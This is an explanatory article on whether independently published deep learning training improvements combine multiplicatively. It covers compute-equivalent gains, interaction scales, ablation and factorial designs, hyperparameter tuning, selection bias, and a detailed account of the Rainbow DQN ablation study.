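# Whether independently discovered deep learning training improvements stack when combined

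## What it means for training improvements to stack, and how it is measured

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers on large collections of examples. Researchers constantly publish changes to this process, such as a new way to arrange the layers, a new rule for updating the network's internal numbers, or a cleaner dataset. A change is a training improvement if it gives a better model for the same amount of computing, or an equally good model for less. Most papers report the gain from one change over one starting point. Training improvements stack to the extent that their gains remain when a developer uses them together. How well they stack affects which changes to put into the next model and how much progress to expect from many small discoveries.

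*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) starts from the fact that papers usually measure their improvements against different baselines, so model builders cannot tell from the papers whether the improvements will still help when combined. *Deep Learning Pitfalls Encountered while Developing DAWNBench*, a post by the Stanford DAWN group behind that training-speed benchmark, gives a numerical example. One technique sped up training 3.1× and another 3× on MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits. The question is whether combining both with larger batches of examples per step could cut training on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, from an hour to seven minutes.

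The group did not have that answer, but it tried a different combination. Stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training, should have given a speedup of about 1.25×, and using four graphics processors instead of one should have given 4×. The ideal product was 5×, but the group measured 1.62×. Part of the shortfall arose because four processors give 4× only if the batches are large enough to keep them all busy, and with larger batches the network no longer reached the target accuracy. The 1.62× comes from runs at the original batch size, which could not reach the full 4×.

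### A training run and its noise

A training run starts from a network whose parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, have random values. The training program feeds in a batch of examples, compares the network's predictions with the right answers, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. The loss measures the size of the error, so lower is better. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this loss over a test text and report it in nats per token. A loss of 3 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 20, since e³ is about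 20. For tasks with a single right answer, such as naming the object in a photograph, researchers more often report accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, or the error rate, the share that are wrong.

Hyperparameters are settings that people or tuning programs choose before a training run and adjust between runs, whereas the model learns its parameters during the run. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of the learning rate, a multiplier that sets how far each step moves the parameters. A recipe is the full set of choices: the architecture, the data, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter updates), the regularisation (measures against memorising the training examples) and the hyperparameters. The baseline is the recipe without the change under test. A gain is always a comparison between two recipes, so a weak or badly tuned baseline inflates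 it.

Two runs of the same recipe also differ. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the initial parameters and the order of the data, and repeating a run with new seeds shows how much of a measured gain could be luck. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and finds that training went much the same way across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), however, finds that benchmark accuracy varied greatly from seed to seed in models of 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The variation remained substantial when the data order was fixed and only the initial parameters changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, stayed fairly stable.

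When testing whether improvements stack, noise in the gain matters more than noise in the score. Two 2026 papers tested a short warm-up on an artificial language of nested brackets before training on real text, and they differed on how steady the gain was. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the baseline's average score was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 in three seeds, and the warm-up added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. But its effect on a grammar test in the same seeds ranged from a drop of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports running identical set-ups three times each, with some gaining in one run and losing in another. A gain of a percent or two from a single run of each recipe is therefore weak evidence, and an interaction between two such gains is weaker still.

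### Compute-equivalent gain

Papers report gains in different units, and even gains in the same unit may not be comparable. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. The first cuts the error rate from 5.01% to 0.01%, a factor of about 500, while the second cuts it only from 11% to 6%. They instead fixed a level of performance and counted the compute (arithmetic operations) that different methods needed to reach it. By that measure, matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

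Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned this into a general procedure:

1. Train the unmodified model with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C plus the change.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the unmodified model would need to match the changed one.
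4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

If the unmodified model would need five times the compute to match the modified one, the gain is 5×. Davidson and colleagues devised this procedure for enhancements that developers add after training, such as teaching a model to use a search engine. Because they worked from other people's published results, they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. They warn that a 5× gain on one benchmark may be worth less overall than five times the compute, since extra compute tends to help on all kinds of tasks and an enhancement may help on only one.

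Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, apply the idea to training itself and let the gain vary with scale. They define f(C) so that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) matches the old recipe with compute C. If loss is plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, with one curve for each recipe, the horizontal gap between the curves at a chosen loss gives the compute-equivalent gain. If the curves are parallel, the gain is the same at every loss. If the gap widens or narrows, the improvement depends on scale, and a single figure describes it only at the scale tested. If one recipe levels off before it reaches the chosen loss, the gain has no finite value.

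The choice of accuracy target can greatly change the measured efficiency gain. Hernandez and Brown note that AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data and finished at 79.1%. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes, the 44× gain would have been 30×. Smoothing the later models' learning-rate schedules often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four because they reached AlexNet's accuracy sooner, though their final accuracy did not meaningfully change.

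Gundlach and colleagues, for example, compared SwiGLU, a newer version of the non-linear function inside each layer, with the older GeLU. They trained small Transformers (the standard architecture for language models) of about 3.6 million parameters, tried several learning rates for each variant, and measured the compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats. SwiGLU was 1.17× more efficient. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss that every variant in their tests could reach. A model at that loss typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 200, so the 1.17× gain was measured on very weak models.

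### Adding or multiplying

Whether two improvements appear to stack fully depends on whether their gains are added or multiplied. Suppose a baseline classifier has a 20% error rate, and each of two changes alone cuts the error by a tenth, to 18%. If each change still cuts the error by a tenth when they are combined, the error falls to 16.2%. This drop of 3.8 percentage points is 0.2 points less than the sum of the two separate 2-point drops, but it is exactly what multiplying the error reductions predicts, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

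Medical statisticians face this problem when they test pairs of treatments. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines an interaction, the amount by which one factor alters the benefit of another, on two scales. Let p₀₀ be the rate with neither treatment, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the rates with one, and p₁₁ the rate with both. On the additive scale the interaction is p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, and zero means none. On the multiplicative scale it is (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁), and one means none. For the classifier, the additive result is 16.2 − 18 − 18 + 20 = 0.2 and the multiplicative result is (16.2 × 20) / (18 × 18) = 1, so there is an interaction only on the additive scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* treats this dependence on scale as a general property of interactions. The difference is slight for two small gains but grows as more changes are combined.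 Ten changes that each cut the error by a tenth leave an error of 7% if they multiply, whereas adding up their percentage-point gains predicts an error of 0%.

One would expect compute savings to multiply, because a change that halves the compute a run needs should do so whether the run needs 100 units or 50. Gundlach and colleagues describe the conventional assumption that a 2× gain and a 3× gain together give 6×. Compute-equivalent gains are independent if they multiply in this way, and the experiments in this field in effect test whether they do.

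A gain reported as a product of two factors is not always evidence that separate improvements stack. Hernandez and Brown break down the 44× reduction in training compute for EfficientNet, the most efficient model in their comparison, into 22× fewer passes through the data and 2× fewer operations per pass. These factors multiply to 44 because total compute is by definition the number of passes times the operations per pass, so the breakdown is not a test of whether two separate inventions combine.

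Loss can be treated the same way after subtracting the part that no model can remove. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the loss of their modern Transformer as 1.9 nats, which represents the unpredictability of the text, plus a part that shrinks with compute to the power 0.093. On that curve, a change that cuts the removable part of the loss by a tenth is equivalent to (1/0.9)^(1/0.093), or about 3.1×, as much compute. Two such cuts in succession are equivalent to about 9.6×, which is 3.1 squared, so gains that compound on the removable loss also compound on compute. Because the exponent is small, a 1% error in the removable loss shifts the compute figure by about 11%, and a modest amount of seed noise can look like a real gain.

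### Four designs and a worked example

Two training improvements can interact in several ways. Overlap means that they provide some of the same benefit, so together they help less than expected from their separate gains. Dependence means that one change helps more, or only helps, when the other is present. Interference means that a change which helps on its own makes the combined recipe worse.

Researchers look for these effects with four kinds of experiment. A single-addition test adds one change to the baseline and measures the gain. An ablation removes one component from the full recipe and measures the loss. A ladder adds the changes one after another and records the result at each step. A factorial experiment runs many on/off combinations of the changes, and a full factorial runs all of them. The table below gives the compute that two hypothetical pairs of changes, A and B, need to reach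 the same target, and what a researcher would conclude from each way of measuring.

| | Overlapping pair | Dependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Compute with neither change | 100 | 100 |
| Compute with A alone | 50 | 100 |
| Compute with B alone | 50 | 100 |
| Compute with both | 40 | 33 |
| Total predicted from single additions | 2 × 2 = 4× | 1 × 1 = 1× |
| Total predicted from ablations | 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56× | 3 × 3 = 9× |
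| Measured total | 2.5× | 3× |

In the overlapping pair, either change alone halves the compute, from 100 to 50. Someone who read the two papers would multiply 2× by 2× and expect a 4× reduction, but using both changes lowers compute to 40, a 2.5× reduction. In an ablation, removing A from the full recipe leaves B alone and raises compute from 40 to 50, a factor of 1.25. Removing B does the same. Each component looks minor because the other provides much of the same saving, and multiplying the two ablation factors gives only 1.56×, less than the actual 2.5×.

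In the dependent pair, by contrast, neither change does anything by itself, so researchers who tested each one alone would discard both. Together they cut compute to a third. Removing either one raises compute from 33 back to 100, so an ablation study would credit each with the full 3× reduction, even with no arithmetical mistake. A reader who multiplied the two would get 9×, overstating the total threefold.

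A report that gains are "less than multiplicative" is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers measured them. If they added each change alone to the baseline and the gains multiply to more than the measured total, some of the changes overlap or, at worst, interfere. If they removed each change from the full combination, the same result has the opposite meaning, that at least some of the changes depend on each other.

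For two changes, the product of the single-addition gains times the product of the ablation gains equals the square of the measured total. For the overlapping pair, 4 × 1.56 = 2.5², and for the dependent pair, 1 × 9 = 3². So if one product overestimates the total, the other must underestimate it. With more than two changes, this holds only if all the interactions are between pairs. It fails if a third change alters how the first two work together.

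The rule detects only the net effect, so an overlapping pair and a dependent pair in the same recipe can offset each other and leave a product that matches the total by accident. It also assumes fair tuning. A recipe tuned with a component in place may perform badly without it until the hyperparameters are retuned, and an ablation that skips this step attributes the whole drop in performance to the component. Finally, the rule requires the total. A paper that only tests each change separately on the baseline never runs the full recipe, and an ablation study, such as the well-known one of the game-playing agent Rainbow, gives a total only if it also runs the baseline under the same conditions.

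### Dividing the credit, and the cost of knowing more

A ladder avoids one of these problems. Its steps always multiply to the measured total, because each step starts where the previous one ended. But it cannot show how much each change contributes, because the measured gains depend on the order. If researchers add A first to the overlapping baseline, A gives 2× and B gives 1.25×. If they add B first, the figures swap. In the dependent pair, whichever change is added first gives no gain, and the other gives 3×. Five changes can be added in 120 orders, and a published ladder shows only one, often the order in which the researchers worked.

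One way to assign credit is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) explains it as a component's contribution averaged over every possible order of adding the components. The values sum to the total, and two components that contribute equally receive equal credit. Applied to the logarithms of the gains in the table, so that multiplying becomes adding, it gives each member of the overlapping pair 1.58× and each member of the dependent pair 1.73×. *SaSi* (2025) uses Shapley values to credit the components of a system that finds protein particles in three-dimensional microscope images, and finds that two of them contribute positively. Shapley values divide credit fairly but are a poor guide to stacking. Both invented pairs have similar, positive values, although one pair overlaps and the members of the other work only together. The 1.58×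 also doesn't match the gain from adding A in either case, since A is worth 2× without B and 1.25× with it.

Measuring how changes interact requires testing them in combination. Each change can be on or off, so testing every combination of k changes takes 2^k runs. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, a statistics lecture (Rocke, 2026), gives the example of five factors, which take 32 runs, or 64 if each combination is run twice. Ten changes take 1,024 runs, whereas a single-addition test, an ablation or a ladder takes only eleven. Statisticians have long reduced the number of runs by testing a balanced fraction of the combinations, as Sengupta did with 16 of the 32 for five changes to a small language model.

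Noise further increases the number of runs needed. If the loss varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, independently across runs, then a single gain, the difference between two runs, has standard deviation √2 σ, or about 1.4σ. The additive interaction between two changes is usually smaller than a single gain, but it is calculated from four runs and has standard deviation 2σ. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many seeds. A compromise that needs fewer runs is to test the baseline, the full recipe, every single addition and every single removal with a few seeds each. That takes 2k + 2 configurations for k changes, or twelve for five, and gives the measured total and both products that the rule compares with it.

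## Why gains may multiply, overlap or depend on one another

Researchers seldom run enough combinations to measure interactions, so most estimates of a combined gain rest on an assumption about how separate gains combine, usually that they multiply. Hernandez and Brown are often read as supporting this assumption, but they multiply algorithmic gains by growth in hardware and spending, not by one another. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times more efficient, which they combine into a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They say only that algorithmic gains "may compose in a hard to predict, non-linear manner" with one another.

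Their own figures support this. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using statistics of the current batch, gave a 14× gain in the paper that introduced it. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 60×. Yet ShuffleNet, a later network that uses batch normalisation and a sparse design like GoogLeNet's, achieved only a 25× gain over AlexNet. The 14× gain was measured at a higher accuracy target, so the comparison is imperfect, but the shortfall is large.

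Gundlach and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues for the convention of multiplying separate gains. Davidson and colleagues, however, suspect that when several enhancements serve the same task, the total gain is much lower than the product one might "naively expect", partly because multiplying would soon give implausibly large numbers. They could not check this because few studies reported both separate and combined results.

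### Savings on a scaling curve

The case for multiplying is easiest to see on Gundlach and colleagues' loss curve for their modern Transformer, which in full is:

loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Here C is training compute in arithmetic operations and 1.9 nats is the loss floor. A change that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss makes a run with compute C perform as if it had 2C. Since 2^(−0.093) is about 0.94, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by about 6%. A second, independent 2× saving shrinks what remains above the floor by about another 6%.

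A loss of 5.3 nats is 3.4 nats above the floor. From there, the first saving lowers the loss by 0.212 nats and the second by 0.199, for a total of 0.411. The total would be 0.424 if the second saving lowered the loss as much as the first. So two gains that multiply exactly in compute, to 4×, nearly add in loss. Independent savings should therefore produce a ladder whose loss drops roughly add up.

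The same 2× compute saving reduces loss by less as models improve. If the curve still holds at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the amount of training compute Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, loss is only 0.76 nats above the floor, and doubling compute lowers it by 0.047 nats. A drop of 0.05 nats is therefore equivalent to about 1.2× compute on the weak model and about 2.1× on the strong one. Someone who compares gains in nats across the two may see diminishing returns even though the compute saving is the same.

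That large budget is far beyond the models they trained, which had at most 29 million parameters. Other groups have fitted exponents from 0.092 to 0.154, and at 0.154 a doubling cuts about 10%. The argument also holds only if each change leaves the exponent the same, because a gain that varies with scale can't be expressed as a single multiplier.

### Savings in time

Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step. If a new optimiser halves the number of steps and a new implementation makes each step 1.5× as fast, together they make training 3× as fast, provided that neither affects the other.

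Savings inside a training step combine differently, because the times taken by its parts add up. Suppose attention, which lets a Transformer combine information from different tokens, takes half of each step, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, take the other half. Doubling the speed of either one cuts the step time from 1 to 0.75, a gain of 1.33×. Doubling the speed of both gives 2×, more than the 1.78× expected from multiplying the separate gains, because once attention is faster, the feed-forward layers take up two thirds of the step instead of half, and speeding them up saves a larger share of the time. Under Amdahl's law, if a part takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole step becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

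Gains depend more strongly on one another when two parts of the system run at the same time. While the processor trains on one batch, the data loader reads and prepares the next, so each step takes as long as the slower of the two. If each takes 100 milliseconds, halving only one of these times gives no speedup, but halving both makes training twice as fast. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2023) reports that an 18-layer ResNet image classifier seemed hardly faster to train than a 34-layer one because the loader could not supply images any faster.

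A slow loader can also hide the extra time a method takes. Sharpness-aware minimisation, for example, computes an extra gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameters) at every step to find solutions that generalise better. Suppose that the network takes 50 milliseconds per step, the loader takes 100, and the extra gradient doubles the network's time to 100. The method then adds no time, because each step already had to wait 100 milliseconds for the loader. If it also needs 20% fewer steps, training is 1.25× faster. But with a faster loader that takes 25 milliseconds, the method doubles the length of each step, and the run takes 1.6 times as long as it would without the method, so the two improvements interfere.

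Reducing arithmetic does not always save time. When Bartoldson and colleagues split the large matrices in a ResNet-50 into smaller factors, the operation count fell but the runtime rose, because memory access limited the speed. Improvements in the same recipe can therefore stack differently when measured by operation count than when measured by runtime.

### Shared limits and single slots

Gains are most likely to overlap when several changes address the same problem. Regularisers, for example, all address overfitting, the memorising of training examples. Suppose the best total strength of regularisation is 3 units, and a total strength of x units adds 0.1 × (3 − x)² percentage points of error. With no regulariser, the excess error is 0.9 points. One regulariser of strength 2 cuts it to 0.1, so three papers could each propose such a regulariser and correctly report a gain of 0.8 points. Combining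 two of them gives a strength of 4 and the same excess error of 0.1, so the second adds nothing. Combining all three gives a strength of 6 and raises the excess error back to 0.9. Weakening each regulariser would avoid this excess strength, but no setting could gain more than the 0.9 points that overfitting originally added.

Even one regulariser can hurt when overfitting is not what limits performance. Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM on a large web dataset with and without dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and tuned the learning rate for both. The best loss was 6.5 nats with the dropout settings recommended by earlier work and 5.9 without dropout. Bartoldson and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 recipes that differed only in their regularisers, and found that the regularisers lowered accuracy in short runs but raised it in long ones. A regulariser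 that looks useless in a short run may therefore help in a recipe that trains for longer.

Some changes cannot stack because they are alternatives for the same component. A network can use several regularisers, but each parameter update comes from one optimiser and each layer normally uses one activation function. In their small Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues found AdamW 1.67× more efficient than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and found a negligible difference between AdamW and its predecessor Adam. Each is therefore about 1.67× more efficient than SGD. Multiplying the two gains gives 2.8×, but using either optimiser gives only about 1.67×. The error grows with the number of alternatives. If ten activation functions are each 1.1× more efficient than the old one, multiplying their gains gives 2.6×, but a network that uses one of them gains only 1.1×.

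The best choice for one part of a training setup can depend on the other parts. Adam saves compute on Transformers, yet Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the best LSTMs used SGD or RMSProp, another adaptive optimiser. Optimiser gains measured on one architecture may therefore not carry over to the other.

### Hyperparameters that move

A change can also shift the best settings for everything else. Near its minimum, loss is roughly a parabola in the logarithm of the learning rate, the shape Gundlach and colleagues fitted to find good rates. Suppose a learning rate that is off by a factor of two raises the loss by 0.02 nats, so a factor of four raises it by 0.08. Changes A and B each lower the loss by 0.05 nats when the learning rate is retuned, and each halves the best learning rate. At the old learning rate, either change alone lowers the loss by 0.03 nats. If their gains and shifts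 combine independently, the two together lower it by 0.02 nats at the old rate and by 0.10 after retuning.

| | At the old learning rate | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from A | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gain from B | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gain from both | 0.02 | 0.10 |

At the old rate, the combination does worse than either change alone, so the changes appear to interfere. After retuning, their gains add in full. If B had doubled the best rate instead of halving it, the two shifts would have cancelled, and the combination would have gained 0.10 nats without retuning, compared with 0.03 for each change alone. Poor tuning can therefore make two independent changes appear to interfere with or depend on each other.

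The best value for one setting can depend on the others. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work showing that a high learning rate calls for less weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters), and builders of ResNet recipes have had to lower weight decay as they added other regularisers. Settings may also explain part of the 1.67× gap between SGD and AdamW. Gundlach and colleagues used a small batch and high momentum for SGD, following a study that found only a very small gap between the two optimisers under the right settings. They could hardly scale up SGD training with batches above 128.

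Tuning can also bias tests of single methods. Bartoldson and colleagues tested published speedup methods one at a time on ResNet-50. Nearly all of them did worse than training for fewer passes through the data with the learning-rate schedule shortened to match. But recipes that combined many methods reached a far better trade-off between time and accuracy than the best single methods. This suggests that the methods complement each other, but Bartoldson and colleagues took each method's settings from the combined recipes where they could. Those settings may have suited the combination better than the method on its own, so part of the apparent benefit of combining could come from tuning.

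### Luck in choosing what to publish

Even when changes don't interact, their combination can fall short because their separate gains were overestimated. Suppose a researcher tries 20 changes that do nothing, trains each once, and reports the best. Noise alone will make that change look about 1.9 standard deviations better than the average candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. A common approximation for K candidates, √(2 ln K), gives 2.4 for 20 and is accurate only when K is large.

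Selecting the candidate with the highest measured gain inflates that gain even when some candidates really help. Suppose the candidates' true gains average zero and vary as much as the noise does. Hu and Tang's formula then implies that the best of 20 measures about 2.6 noise standard deviations above zero, of which only half is real. The reported gains of two such winners from two papers add up to 5.3 standard deviations, but combining the changes yields 2.6 on average if they don't interact.

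Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version whenever it scored better on a small set of questions. When the models reused the same 16 questions throughout, their final scores exceeded their accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The models changed their instructions rather than their training, but a research group makes the same kind of choice when it adds training changes one at a time and keeps whatever beats the previous version on the same benchmark, so the total gain it records is inflated.

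The problem is older than language models. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) criticises reporting the score of a new design's "best single model", since the expected best score rises with the number of runs. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examines Orcetra, a tool that automatically chooses and trains models, whose reported result was the best of many scores on the test set. On 78% of datasets, the gap between Orcetra and its best competitor was smaller than the inflation expected from picking the best score. The estimate uses the √(2 ln K) shortcut, so 78% is probably somewhat high. Davidson and colleagues add that authors may choose the datasets and metrics on which their method does best, a bias that running new seeds would not remove.

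### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations predict that combined improvements will yield less than the product of their published gains, so a shortfall alone does little to identify its cause. The explanations differ in what they predict will happen next.

| Explanation | Combined gain compared with the product of single gains | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent savings | Equal | None needed; the product should hold on new seeds |
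| Parts of one step, or a slow loader | Larger, in time only | Time each part of the step |
| Shared limit | Smaller, even after tuning | Relax the limit, for example with more data; all the gains should shrink |
| One slot | No combination exists | Compare the alternatives directly |
| Shifted hyperparameters | Smaller or larger | Retune; the difference should disappear |
| Selection | Smaller | Repeat the single additions; they should shrink too |

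Suppose two papers report that changes A and B each give a 1.2× saving, but a developer who combines them gets 1.2× instead of 1.44×. The developer can start by rerunning all four configurations (neither change, A alone, B alone and both) with new seeds and on test data that wasn't used to choose A or B. If A and B now give 1.1× each and the combination still gives about 1.2×, the gains multiply as expected (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21) and the original estimates were inflated. Inflated estimates may also be one reason published language-model changes often fail to replicate.

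If the single gains hold up, the developer can next tune each configuration separately. If the shortfall remains, the developer can train on much more data. Two regularisers that overlapped because both reduced overfitting should then each lose most of their benefit, whereas two changes that overlap for another reason should not. Throughout, recording the number of steps to the target separately from the time per step helps, because a loader bottleneck affects only the time per step.

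Tuning, however, reintroduces selection bias. A developer who tries 20 settings for the combination and three for the baseline, then keeps the best result from each, gives the combination an advantage of about one noise standard deviation, even if the settings make no difference. All four configurations (the baseline, each change alone and both together) therefore need the same number of trials, and the final comparison needs seeds not used for tuning. With eight learning rates and five fresh seeds per configuration, testing a single pair of changes takes 52 runs.

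## Removing one component at a time in game-playing agents

In *Rainbow*, a well-known ablation study, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six published extensions of DQN, a program that learns to play video games, into one agent. They then trained six more versions, each missing one extension.

### DQN and its faults

DQN (deep Q-network) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of from examples with right answers. Its network looks at the last four screen images of an Atari game and outputs a value for each possible action. The value estimates the total future reward that follows the action, with a reward k steps away multiplied by 0.99^k. DQN usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability it takes a random one in order to explore. It stores its last million steps in a replay memory and trains on random batches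 of 32 of them. For each stored step, the training program nudges the network's estimate towards a target:

target = reward + 0.99 × (highest value of any action in the next state)

DQN's training target depends on the network's own estimates, so DQN computes it with an older copy of the network, called the target network, which it updates at intervals. This keeps learning relatively stable.

Each of the six extensions repairs a different fault in this scheme.

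Double Q-learning corrects Q-learning's tendency to overestimate the value of actions. Suppose three actions are each worth 10, and the network estimates them at 8, 10 and 12. Standard Q-learning uses the highest estimate, 12, so its target is too high even though the errors average zero. In double Q-learning, the current network picks the action and the target network supplies its value, so an error in one is less likely to inflate the target.

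DQN samples stored steps uniformly, so it spends much of its training on steps it already predicts well. Prioritised replay instead samples each step with probability proportional to its last prediction error raised to a power. Rainbow uses a power of 0.5, so a step with four times the error is sampled twice as often.

DQN estimates the value of each action separately, even in situations where the choice hardly matters. A dueling network instead splits its final layers into two streams, one for the value of the situation and one for the advantage of each action over the average, and adds their outputs. Learning about a situation from one action then helps it estimate the values of the others.

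Multi-step targets spread information about rewards faster. DQN's target contains only one real reward, so a reward takes many updates to affect the estimated values of the states that led to it. A three-step target sums three discounted real rewards, then adds the network's estimate of later rewards.

Distributional learning estimates the probabilities of an action's possible returns instead of their average. An action that always earns 5 and one that earns 0 or 10 with equal chance have the same average, so DQN values them equally. Rainbow's method, C51, assigns a probability to each of 51 evenly spaced returns from −10 to 10.

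In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must carry out a long sequence of actions before the first reward, and occasional random moves rarely produce it. Noisy networks improve exploration by adding random noise to the network's weights. The network learns how much of the noise to ignore, and can learn this at different rates in different situations.

Hessel and colleagues chose extensions for Rainbow that address different problems, and included only one of the many exploration methods. Rainbow is therefore a favourable test of stacking, because its components were unlikely to be substitutes for one another.

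### Making the parts fit

Combining the six extensions required some changes. Multi-step targets and distributional learning both alter the target, so Hessel and colleagues merged them. The merged target takes the distribution of returns three steps ahead, scales it by 0.99³, shifts it by the three discounted rewards, and maps the result back onto the 51 fixed values. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from this target. For double Q-learning, the current network picks the action three steps ahead and the target network provides the distribution for that action.

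Prioritised replay originally ranked memories by the error in the average value, but Rainbow ranks them by the KL loss that the agent now minimises. Its dueling network outputs 51 numbers for each action instead of one. Noisy layers replace all the ordinary linear layers, and the agent no longer takes random actions.

Rainbow also changes DQN's training settings. Hessel and colleagues considered a half, a quarter and a sixth of DQN's learning rate and chose a quarter, 0.0000625. Rainbow starts learning after 80,000 frames (screen images) instead of 200,000. It uses the Adam optimiser instead of RMSProp, a seventh change that none of the ablations undid.

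Hessel and colleagues could not search all the settings exhaustively, so they started from the values in each extension's own paper and tuned the most sensitive ones by hand, one at a time. For example, they compared targets of one, three and five steps and found that three did best by the end of training. The full agent could probably score higher with more tuning. The tuning also favours the full agent over its ablations, since the ablations used the same reduced learning rate.

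### How much the combination gained

Hessel and colleagues tested the agents on 57 Atari games, using the same settings for every game. They scaled each score so that random play gives 0% and a human expert's average gives 100%, and compared agents by their median across the games. They scored each agent on games that began with up to 30 idle moves and again on games that began from a position in a human expert's game. The expert starts test whether the agent has merely learned its own usual openings.

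| Agent | Median score, idle starts | Median score, human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| DQN with double Q-learning | 117% | 110% |
| The same with prioritised replay | 140% | 128% |
| Double Q-learning with dueling | 151% | 117% |
| A3C (uses multi-step targets) | not available | 116% |
| DQN with noisy networks | 118% | 102% |
| DQN with distributional learning | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

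Rainbow beat every other agent but gained less than the separate results would predict. With idle starts, double Q-learning added 38 points to DQN. Prioritised replay and dueling added 23 and 34 points to double Q-learning, while noisy networks and distributional learning added 39 and 85 points to DQN. Adding all of these gains to DQN's 79% gives 298%, and multiplying the ratios gives about 560%. Rainbow reached 223%, even though it also has multi-step targets, which neither prediction includes. With human starts, the sum is 226%, and Rainbow scored 153%.

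The comparison is rough because medians need not add, some of the scores come from earlier papers, and A3C is a different algorithm that trains on many copies of a game at once. But the shortfall appears under both ways of starting a game, which suggests that the extensions' benefits overlap. Hessel and colleagues call the extensions largely complementary, which is fair in that the combination beat each of them, but the gains did not fully stack.

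Rainbow's gains are more impressive in learning speed. It matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames, whereas a full run lasts 200 million, so it needed up to 29 times less experience. As with image classifiers, the size of the gain depends on the target. Rainbow passed the best final score of any other agent by 44 million frames, about 4.5 times fewer than a full run. On a single graphics processor, 7 million frames take less than 10 hours and a full run takes about 10 days. Running times differed by less than 20% between variants, so needing less experience reduces compute by roughly the same factor.

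### The six ablations

Removing prioritised replay or multi-step targets caused the largest drops in the median score. Both drops appeared early in training, and removing multi-step targets also lowered the final score. The full agent beat either of these two ablations in 53 of the 57 games.

Distributional learning came next, but its effect depended on the length of training. For the first 40 million frames, the agent without it did as well as the full one. After that it fell behind, mainly on games where the agents played near or above human level. An ablation study that stopped at 40 million frames would have shown no benefit from distributional learning, although it gave the largest gain of any extension added directly to DQN. The ablation also doesn't isolate the effect of distributional learning, because removing it changes how prioritised replay works. Rainbow prioritises stored experiences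 by the KL loss, which exists only with distributional learning.

Noisy networks raised the median, but unevenly. Without them the agent did much worse on several games and slightly better on others.

Dueling did not significantly change the median score, though it may have helped on games where the agent played well above human level and hurt on games where the agent played below human level. The median over 57 games is the 29th-ranked score, so a component can raise scores on some games and lower them on others without changing the median.

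Double Q-learning also had a limited effect on the median, and it helped or harmed depending on the game. To find out why, Hessel and colleagues compared the trained agents' predictions with the returns the agents went on to earn. The true returns were often above 10, the highest value Rainbow's distribution covers, so the agent underestimated them. Hessel and colleagues suggest that this cap counteracts the overestimation that double Q-learning was designed to correct, and that double Q-learning may matter more if the range is widened.

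If this explanation is right, double Q-learning and distributional learning overlap by accident. Double Q-learning is designed to lower inflated value estimates, while distributional learning lowers them because its range of values is narrow. The scores fit this explanation, since double Q-learning raised DQN's median score from 79% to 117% but had little effect in an agent that already used distributional learning. The overlap would be hard to spot from the two original papers, because distributional learning was not presented as a cure for overestimation.

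Hessel and colleagues conclude that all but one of the six components gave clear benefits, but two of them, dueling and double Q-learning, made little difference to the median results.

### What removing one part cannot show

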